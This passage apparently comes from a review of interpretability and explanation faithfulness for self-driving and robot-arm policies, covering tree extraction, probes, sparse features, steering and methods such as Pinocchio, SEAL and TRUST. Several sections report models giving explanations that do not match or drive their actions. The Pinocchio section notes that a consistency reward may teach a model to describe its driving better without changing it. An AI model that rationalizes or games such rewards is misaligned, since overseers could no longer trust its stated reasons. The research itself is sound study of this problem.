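Maps work less well for tasks with several stages. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods gave similar maps for a navigating robot even when it had moved on to a different part of its instructions. An operator could not have told from the map, for example, whether the robot was still looking for the door or had started looking for the stairs.

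### Copying the policy into a tree

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "is anyone within 20 metres?", that leads to an action. People can follow a small tree, so engineers sometimes train one to imitate a neural network and then read the tree. They usually measure success by how often the tree and the network choose the same action.

A tree can match most of a car's decisions and still get the dangerous ones wrong. Suppose a car makes 10,000 recorded decisions, and a pedestrian steps into the road in 100 of them. A tree that matches the car on 9,500 decisions has 95% agreement, but its 500 mismatches could include all 100 pedestrian cases. It would then match the car in 96% of the other cases but lead readers to conclude that the car never brakes for pedestrians. The same could happen with 99% agreement if all 100 mismatches were pedestrian cases.

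Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama prove a more extreme version of this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They construct a task in which a policy that makes the best choice at every step but one earns no reward, while a policy that makes the wrong choice at every step but the last earns almost the maximum.

Their method, VIPER, therefore gives more weight to decisions where a mistake would be costly. It trains a tree on the network's choices, lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and trains a new tree on the larger collection. It samples each situation in proportion to

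weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min<sub>a</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the reward the network can expect from situation *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is what it can expect if it first takes action *a*. If braking for a pedestrian is worth 100 points and the worst alternative is worth −900, the weight is 1,000. On an empty road, where the worst choice might cost one point, the weight is 1.

On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that played perfectly, compared with 7,967 nodes for a method without the weighting. Even 769 nodes is a lot to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always list the rules behind a single action, but nobody could work through a deep tree by hand.

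The tree may also reach the same actions in a different way from the network. The Pong network used images, while the tree used seven numbers that described the ball and paddle, so the tree's rules can't be the network's calculation. In a simpler version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a proof-checking program to search a 31-node tree for mistakes. They found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The original network did not make that mistake, so an investigator who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed the mistake to the network.

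Bastani and colleagues avoid this problem because they want the tree to replace the network. A tree trained to imitate a controller may misdescribe the controller's decisions, but this can't happen when the tree itself controls the machine. After correcting their tree, they proved that it never loses the simple game.

### Showing people selected moments

People can also learn about a policy by watching it, but most hours of driving are uneventful. Baier and colleagues mention HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Amir and Amir that shows people the moments where the agent's value estimates for its best and worst actions differ most. This criterion is much like VIPER's weighting. A summary of a car's driving would include pedestrians at crossings and leave out most motorway driving.

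The moments in the summary are selected using the agent's own estimates of how good its actions are. A car that has not learned that a child beside a parked van is a danger will rate all its actions there about equally, so the summary will omit the moment an operator most needs to watch. A clip of a car braking at a crossing also doesn't show whether it braked for the pedestrian or for the painted lines.

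A summary in words can cover more behaviour than a few clips. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026), a report on doctoral research presented at the AAMAS conference, describes a system that converts an agent's recorded experience into text and has a language model summarise it in stages. Because a language model's wording varies from run to run, the system produces several summaries and combines them. The resulting summaries were close to analyses written by experts, and users strongly preferred them to selected demonstrations.

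Admoni warns that as such summaries become more abstract and fluent, it gets harder to check whether they match what the agent does. Users' preferences don't show whether a summary is accurate. Neither the summaries nor the clips show why the agent acts as it does.

In related work on language models, Admoni measured the faithfulness of explanations by comparing the parts of the input that most affected a model's decision with the parts that most affected its explanation. How well the two matched was largely unrelated to the model's accuracy, so a model that usually decides correctly may still give unfaithful explanations.

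### Probes and sparse features

A neural network calculates an action in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as whether a pedestrian is present. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the policy may not use it.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested vision-language-action models for robot arms with correct, empty, negated and other instructions. Probes identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told one model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

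Whether the instruction mattered depended on the scene. Without an instruction, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time when the objects in view made the task clear, but only 12% of the time when they left the goal open. This matches the pattern Trinh and colleagues found for written reasoning. However, the models varied a lot, and one version of SmolVLA never succeeded without an instruction, even on tasks with clear visual cues.

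A probe can find only what researchers think to look for. To discover what else is there, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations *h* as a combination of "features":

*h* ≈ *D* · *z*

Each column of *D* is a direction in the activations, and *z* lists how active each feature is. Most entries of *z* are zero. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), for example, uses 2,048 features and lets at most 64 be active at once. Features are useful because each is more likely to represent one thing than a single number in the network, which often helps represent several unrelated things.

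People then name a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active. If those moments all show a car ahead, they label the feature "car ahead". That label is a guess, with the same weakness as an interpretation of a saliency map. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoids some of the guesswork by choosing the features in advance, so researchers can check them against known facts.

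### Changing the feature to see what moves

To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers set it higher or lower while the policy is running, which they call steering. If "slow" really means slow, raising it should slow the robot down. The results vary between models and even between opposite features in the same model:

| Model | What the researchers changed | Did the movement change as predicted? |
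|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated arm | Raised "fast" or "slow" neurons | Yes: movements were 28% larger on average with "fast" than with "slow" |
| π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, real arm | Raised "low" or "slow" neurons | Yes |
| π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, real arm | Raised "high" or "fast" neurons | No: close to normal behaviour |
| SMTS, driving | Raised features that respond to red lights, stop signs or pedestrians | In 61% of cases |
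| π<sub>0.5</sub>, simulated arm | Replaced activations with those from another task | 99.6% of the time |
| GR00T N1.5, simulated arm | Replaced activations with those from another task | 57.0% of the time |
| SmolVLA, simulated arm | Replaced activations with those from another task | 52.1% of the time |

The first three rows come from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with single neurons instead of a sparse autoencoder. They found the words each neuron made most likely and grouped neurons whose words had similar meanings. Raising random neurons had little effect on the real arm, so the meaning seems to matter. They suggest that raising the "high" and "fast" neurons had no effect because the arm's normal movement was already high and fast for the model. The speed test was also limited,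 because the researchers calculated the slower commands but the arm carried out only the normal ones.

The driving result is weaker. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built SMTS, a small model that uses one front camera and produces no written reasoning. They edited images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or pedestrian, and recorded which features responded. They then raised each feature and measured the change in braking. The two effects had the same direction in 61% of cases, when guessing would give about 50%, and their correlation was only 0.17. A feature's response to red lights therefore does little to predict how much it affects braking. The car also never followed the altered paths, so small effects could not accumulate.

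In the same study, researchers combined 9,000 images with different route instructions and records of the car's recent motion. About two-thirds of the variation in the features came from the route and the motion alone, so the image played a fairly small part. An investigator who searched the features only for pedestrians and traffic lights could miss much of what influenced the car's driving.

Grant and colleagues made a much larger change by recording a model's activations during one task and inserting them while it attempted another. On a real arm running π<sub>0.5</sub>, the inserted activations made the arm do the recorded task in all 26 trials, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. Random changes of the same size did so once in 48 trials. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

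They conclude that the policy replays movements tied to fixed positions. But they overwrote two of the last layers before the movement output, so they may have done little more than play back a finished command. Without the transplant, the arm went to the object's new position, so it could use what its camera showed. Another of their experiments is better evidence that researchers can find a goal inside a model. When they gave the models no instruction but edited the activations where one would have been, four of the five models again chose the right goal. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not restore the right choice.

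The effects of removing features are harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues found that removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the model and task group. This is probably because several features carry the same information. In parts of π<sub>0.5</sub> and GR00T, removing one feature often ruined the robot's performance. If a robot stops working after its "grasp" feature is removed, it may have needed that feature for grasping, or the removal may have disrupted everything that followed.

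### A "car ahead" feature in the traffic-light score

A feature can also be active without affecting the decision. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studied GTRS and iPad, two driving models that score possible paths and choose the best. It ranked features by how active they were and, separately, by how much they contributed to the chosen path's score. The two rankings differed considerably. In one scene, a feature for the yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but lowered the score of the chosen path, which went straight.

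GTRS has separate scores for avoiding collisions, making progress, obeying traffic lights and so on. Motzkus and Bernhard found that "car ahead" features influenced all of them, including the traffic-light score. They think the model learned that a stopped car often means a red light. Relying on this would usually work, but it could fail if the car ahead runs the light. They also found that switching off features linked to mistakes improved the model's driving, including its compliance with traffic lights.

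This is the problem of the brake lights and the pedestrian again, in a model that writes nothing.

### Who can use this evidence

An engineer with access to the model can act on such findings. Motzkus and Bernhard found, for example, that removing the rear camera's images did not change iPad's features, so the developers could either drop the camera or train the model to use it. After an accident, an investigator could rerun the same model on the recorded images, find the features that lowered the car's speed, and change them to see whether the car would have braked. For this, the developer would have to keep the exact version of the model and all its inputs, not just a video.

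A pedestrian has no access to the model and no time to study it. For them, the car's movement remains the best guide.

An operator is somewhere in between. A display of 64 active features would be useless while a car is waiting at a junction, so software would have to turn them into something like "Stopping for a red light". If it writes that sentence whenever the traffic-light score rules out driving on, it could report the score correctly and still give the operator the wrong reason for the stop. In a model like GTRS, the score may be low mainly because of a stopped car ahead. To check the sentence, engineers would have to change the light and the car ahead separately and see which one made the car stop, just as they would for a reason the model had written itself.

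## Can a robot be made to give truer reasons?

Tests can find misleading reasons only after a model has learned to write them. Engineers have also tried to make a model's reasons truer by changing the examples and rewards it learns from, and by checking its actions or correcting its text while it runs.

### Reasons written with hindsight

The large models that write reasons for recorded drives commonly receive the path the driver went on to take as input, as in AutoVLA. This keeps the text consistent with the driving, but it also lets the models work backwards from that path to a reason.

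In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in 100 scenes where the driver braked hard, stopped or turned sharply. A large model explained each scene twice, using the same images, speed data and instructions. The only difference was that one prompt also listed ten points along the path the car took over the next five seconds. Two people scored all 200 explanations without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

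The annotators found severe hallucinations, such as an invented object or traffic sign that mattered to the decision, in 50% of the explanations written with the path in view and 29% of those written without it. In one case, the model justified a turn with a mandatory-turn sign that didn't exist. When the annotators compared the two explanations of a scene side by side, they preferred the one written without the path in 60.5% of judgements and the one written with it in 24.0%.

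Huang and colleagues compare this to anchoring, the human tendency to let the first piece of information dominate later judgements. A model that has been told the car turned right may invent a reason for the turn if the images don't show one. A driving model trained on such text could learn to do the same. The researchers chose difficult scenes, so error rates are probably lower in ordinary driving. But the 29% error rate shows that hiding the path is not enough to make the training text reliable.

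Hiding the path also means the model may choose a different manoeuvre from the driver's without anyone noticing. To catch this, the researchers have the model first commit to a decision based on the scene alone, such as slowing to a stop. It then receives several possible paths and picks the one closest to its decision. One of them closely matches the driver's real path, so software can check whether the model chose that one.

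Without any extra training, one model picked the right path 56.6% of the time this way, compared with 28.1% when it had the options from the start. Rewarding it for correct choices raised this to 76.4%, but a score for the quality of its reasons barely changed, from 0.431 to 0.442 out of 1. That score reached 0.658 only when the reward also depended on a checklist of facts about the scene, which another model had written without seeing the driver's path. In a second model, rewarding correct choices alone raised the score for reasons from 0.738 to 0.805, and the checklist added little.

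Huang and colleagues call this score "causal faithfulness", but it measures whether the reasons fit the scene and support the stated decision. The model still has the images when it picks a path, so it could base its choice on them without using what it wrote.

### Rewarding consistency

Foutter and colleagues tried to use a reward to connect a model's text to its driving. They built a critic called Pinocchio, which estimates whether the two items in each of the five pairs described earlier agree. The pairs range from the scene and its description to the justification and the path.

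To train the critic, the researchers collected reasoning from annotated human drives and from a driving model, and added examples containing deliberate contradictions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each pair as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 traces, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers then trained a much smaller model on these labels. It was 87% accurate on new examples overall, but only 81% accurate when judging whether the description fitted the scene and 78% when judging whether the description supported the justification.

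The driving model's reward combines its path error with the critic's estimates:

reward = −(path error in metres) + Σ log *c*(*u*, *v*) + format reward

Here *c*(*u*, *v*) is the critic's probability that *u* and *v* agree, and the sum covers the five pairs. The last term rewards the model for setting out its reasoning in the required form. If the critic gives every pair a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If the probability for one pair drops to 0.1, the sum falls to about −2.7. The researchers used equal weights, so one clear contradiction lowers the reward as much as 2.2 metres of extra path error.

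They trained the model on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The table compares it with two other models, one rewarded only for its path and one rewarded for giving reasons like those in the expert data. The second model's reward resembles part of the training described in *Alpamayo-R1*.

| Result on German roads | Path reward only | Reward for expert-like reasons | Pinocchio |
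|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the scene | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification fits the description | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Manoeuvre fits the justification | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path fits the manoeuvre | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path fits the justification | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five agree | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average path error | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio raised overall consistency by 18 points but also increased path error by about 4%. The simpler reward for expert-like reasons achieved most of that consistency gain. Pinocchio did better on the two pairs that involve the path and worse on the two where the critic is weakest. Gemini both supplied the critic's training labels and scored this test, so part of the improvement may reflect Gemini's particular way of judging.

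Another reward came closer to testing whether the text influenced the path, because it used swapped-in reasoning. Consistency with this reward was 43.9%, almost the same as with the path reward alone. But a consistency score doesn't measure whether the path has come to depend on the text, so the reward may have had a benefit that the test missed.

The researchers also tested the models on the 66 scenes with artificial hazards. The Pinocchio model's text was appropriate in 12 scenes (18.2%) and its path in 21 (31.8%). Both were appropriate, with the text giving the hazard as the reason, in only five scenes (7.6%). This was the best result of the four models tested, compared with three scenes for the model rewarded only for its path. Since the Pinocchio model's path was appropriate in nine more scenes than its text, the car responded suitably in at least nine scenes to a hazard that its text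 had not dealt with, as one would expect if the images still guided the path directly.

### Checking the action against the plan

Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and check its actions before the robot carries them out. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, SEAL, for a simulated robot arm. The arm's model might produce a plan to pick up the soup but then move the arm toward the cream cheese. SEAL makes the model generate ten action sequences for the same plan and simulates each one. GPT-4o then compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

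SEAL succeeded 94% to 97% of the time on familiar tasks. It improved on earlier methods by up to 15% when the task combined familiar steps in a new way. With a different camera angle and background, it succeeded only 45% of the time, but that was more than 17 points above the next best method. Checking ten candidates took 347 milliseconds.

The method works only if the model generates at least one good candidate. If each has a 20% chance of fitting the plan, independently of the others, ten candidates give an 89% chance that at least one will. If each has a 2% chance, that figure drops to 18%. SEAL also predicted outcomes by running copies of the simulator the robot was working in. A real robot would instead need a learned model or a digital copy of its surroundings, and mistakes in either could let bad actions through. Wu and colleagues add that GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between the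 gripper and an object.

SEAL gives the plan some influence over the action, since GPT-4o would accept a different candidate if the plan were different. But the plan forecasts what the robot will do rather than giving a reason for it. A car that checked its path against "slow down for the pedestrian" in this way would accept any path that slowed down, even one based entirely on the brake lights ahead.

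The check also assumes that the text is right. That was reasonable for the arm on familiar tasks, where most failures came from the movements, but it is a poor assumption for driving. Yu and colleagues examined 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons and judged 50 unreliable, mostly because they relied on something the images did not support. Only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes were reliable, compared with 61 of 75 for keeping to a lane. Forcing the car to do what it had written would often have made its driving worse.

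The path did not match the text for 26 of the 100 reliable reasons. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although the researchers' automatic monitor raised many false alarms.

### Correcting the text as the model writes it

Karnik and colleagues addressed the unreliable text itself with a system called TRUST. It uses a separate model that receives the camera images and the unfinished text, and estimates how likely the finished text is to be correct. Text counts as correct if the images support its claims and the behaviour it proposes suits the scene. For driving, the researchers trained this model on about 49,000 reasons written by Alpamayo 1.5 and labelled by an AI judge. They chose scenes where Alpamayo's explanations of the same images contradicted each other.

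When the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST adjusts the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*β* · (*g* − average *g*))

The score *g* is the log-odds that the text will be correct if the model writes that token next, and *β* sets the strength of the correction (15 for driving). Suppose the model gives "nudge" a probability of 0.8 and "stop" 0.2, but the score for "stop" is 0.2 higher. The correction multiplies the odds of "stop" by e<sup>3</sup>, or about 20, which raises its probability to 0.83.

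TRUST raised the share of correct reasons from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76% of the incorrect reasons and made about 6% of the correct ones incorrect. In one scene, Alpamayo had planned to nudge left around a stopped vehicle that didn't exist. With TRUST, it wrote that it would stop for the stop sign ahead. A second AI judge rated fewer reasons correct but found a similar improvement, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

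The researchers then had the model drive through 888 simulated clips. They focused on 300 hard ones, in which the car without TRUST had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded drive. Collisions in those clips fell 30.4%, from 46 to 32. Close encounters rose slightly, from 15 to 18.

Across all 888 clips, however, collisions fell only from 144 to 136. They therefore rose from 98 to 104 in the 588 easier clips, although a change that small could be chance. The model had already done badly on the hard clips, so a second attempt would tend to go better anyway. That probably doesn't fully explain the improvement, because another method, which wrote four complete reasons and used the best, did not reduce collisions in the hard clips at all.

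It is less clear that the car avoided collisions because its reasons were truer. In the hard clips, TRUST more than doubled the number of statements about braking or yielding, from 2,701 to 6,066. The car slowed down more after these statements, which is further evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's text affects its speed. But more frequent statements about braking could prevent collisions simply by making the car more cautious, as counterfactual reasoning did in Oh and Lee's models. Inserting the same number of braking statements at random moments would help separate the two explanations.

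TRUST also increases Alpamayo's processing time by about 81%, to 2.27 seconds per step on a powerful graphics card. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 32 metres in that time.

### Which parts of the text reach a robot arm?

TRUST improved the text of DeepThinkVLA, the robot arm model, by even more. The accuracy of its claims about whether the arm was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the accuracy of its claims about what to do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the arm's success rate over 1,509 attempts went from 78.9% to 78.3%, because the corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

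Part of the reason is that the gripper seldom did what the text described. Without TRUST, the fingers moved as stated after 9.0% of the intentions to grasp or release, moved the opposite way after 14.9%, and hardly moved after the rest. With TRUST, they moved as stated after 14.0%. Many of the failures to move may be harmless, because 81% of the model's texts contained such an intention and the arm must often have been on its way to the object. The contradictions are harder to excuse. When the text stated an intention to release something, the fingers closed 23.7% of the time and opened 8.7%.

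This seems to conflict with Trinh and colleagues' finding that the same model responds to the object names in its reasoning. One explanation is that the arm uses the text mainly to identify its target, which the images may not reveal. But the wrist camera can show whether the gripper is holding something, so the arm has little need of the text for that.

If so, TRUST corrected the parts of the text that the arm uses least. Object names were already correct 94.4% of the time and did not improve. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither group tested it directly. Researchers could do so by corrupting the instruction and then restoring only the object's name in one condition and only the state of the grip in another.

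### When the words match but don't matter

In all these remedies, as in any consistency check, the judges can't observe what produced an action. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Pinocchio would give a consistent rationalization a perfect score.

Pinocchio's reward may even encourage rationalization. As with Alpamayo's reward for agreement, the model can change either its path or its words. Moving the path away from the human driver's usually increases the path error, while changing the words carries no penalty, so the best way to increase the reward is often to leave the driving unchanged and describe it better.

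Researchers could check for this by making the same edit to the stated decision before and after the training, and comparing how far the path moves. If the training has made the path depend more on the text, the edit should move the path further afterward. If consistency improves but this effect doesn't change, the model has only become better at describing its driving.

*DeepThinkVLA* (2025) points out that training a robot arm's model to imitate examples can't guarantee that the model's text influences its actions. It therefore adds reinforcement learning to connect the two. Karnik and colleagues tested a version with this training and found that the arm still often failed to act on its corrected text.

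### What it costs to make the action depend on the text

A more direct approach is to design the model so that it must produce its actions from the text it writes, though competitive pressure discourages this. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) trained models to write reasons but prevented the part that produces the actions from using the text. They compared these models with otherwise identical ones that could use the text, and with models that had never learned to write reasons.

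| Result | No reasons in training | Text hidden from the action | Text available to the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score in simulation | 46.4% | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| Time per driving step | 127 ms | 127 ms | 269 ms |
| Robot arm success in altered scenes | 67.6% | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Time per robot arm step | 147 ms | 147 ms | 495 ms |

Learning to write reasons improved performance, but using them when acting made almost no further difference. Writing them took 53% to 70% of the total time. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) similarly concludes that reasoning helps most when it shapes what a model learns internally. A developer who cares only about performance therefore has good reason to make the robot's actions independent of the text it writes.

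Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model could still write reasons while the robot is moving, to help people interpret it. Those reasons might be informative, because the text and the action draw on the same internal calculations. But editing the reasons would not change the action they accompany.

The exception was tasks that required memory. In one, a robot had to press a button a set number of times, but its current camera images didn't show how many presses it had made. Models that kept a written list of completed steps succeeded about 74% of the time, compared with 8% for a model with neither the list nor any training in reasoning. Later actions depended on this list even when the model chose each action without access to the text it wrote at that step. An operator who wants to know why the robot stopped pressing could learn more from the list than from a commentary on what its camera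 shows.

Relying on text can also make a robot less capable. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that reasoning before acting can make stronger models perform worse, and notes that this reasoning adds a step between what the robot perceives and what it does. The effect may depend on the situation. *BLUE* (2026) tested the driving model SimLingo with and without its written reasoning. The text made no measurable difference on most routes, but on a few it made the driving much better or much worse.

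One compromise, used in *DriveMA* (2026), is to replace long reasoning with the name of a single manoeuvre. The resulting model outperformed earlier vision-language-action models on a driving benchmark. People can easily check the stated manoeuvre against what the car does next, but they don't learn the reason for it.

Another approach is to replace the words with something better suited to controlling movement. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) had a model write its "thoughts" as lists of numbers and removed some of the shortcuts that let it choose movements without using them. During training, a second copy of the model also had to use the same numbers to predict the right action. On two real robots, success on individual steps of a task rose by 40.4% and 26.3% over a standard model. The part of the model that chooses actions still received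 the camera images, so it could still base movements on those instead of the numbers. Operators also can't read the numbers, just as they can't read OneVL's vectors.

Engineers can instead keep the text and remove some of the information that competes with it. *GridDriver* (2026) describes a driving model that plans the car's path over the next three seconds. When researchers inserted a warning about a pedestrian, the planned path became 0.48 metres shorter on average. In a version that received no direct data on the car's own motion, the same warning shortened the path by 0.75 metres, so removing that data made the warning's effect more than 50% larger.

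The warning had about the same effect in scenes that contained a pedestrian as across all the scenes tested, so the model seems to have responded to the words without checking them much against the images. *GridDriver* warns that language can override visual evidence in this way, including when the text wrongly indicates that the road is clear. If a third of a car's reasons are unreliable, as Yu and colleagues found with Alpamayo 1.5, making the car act on them would make its explanations more faithful but put its passengers in more danger.
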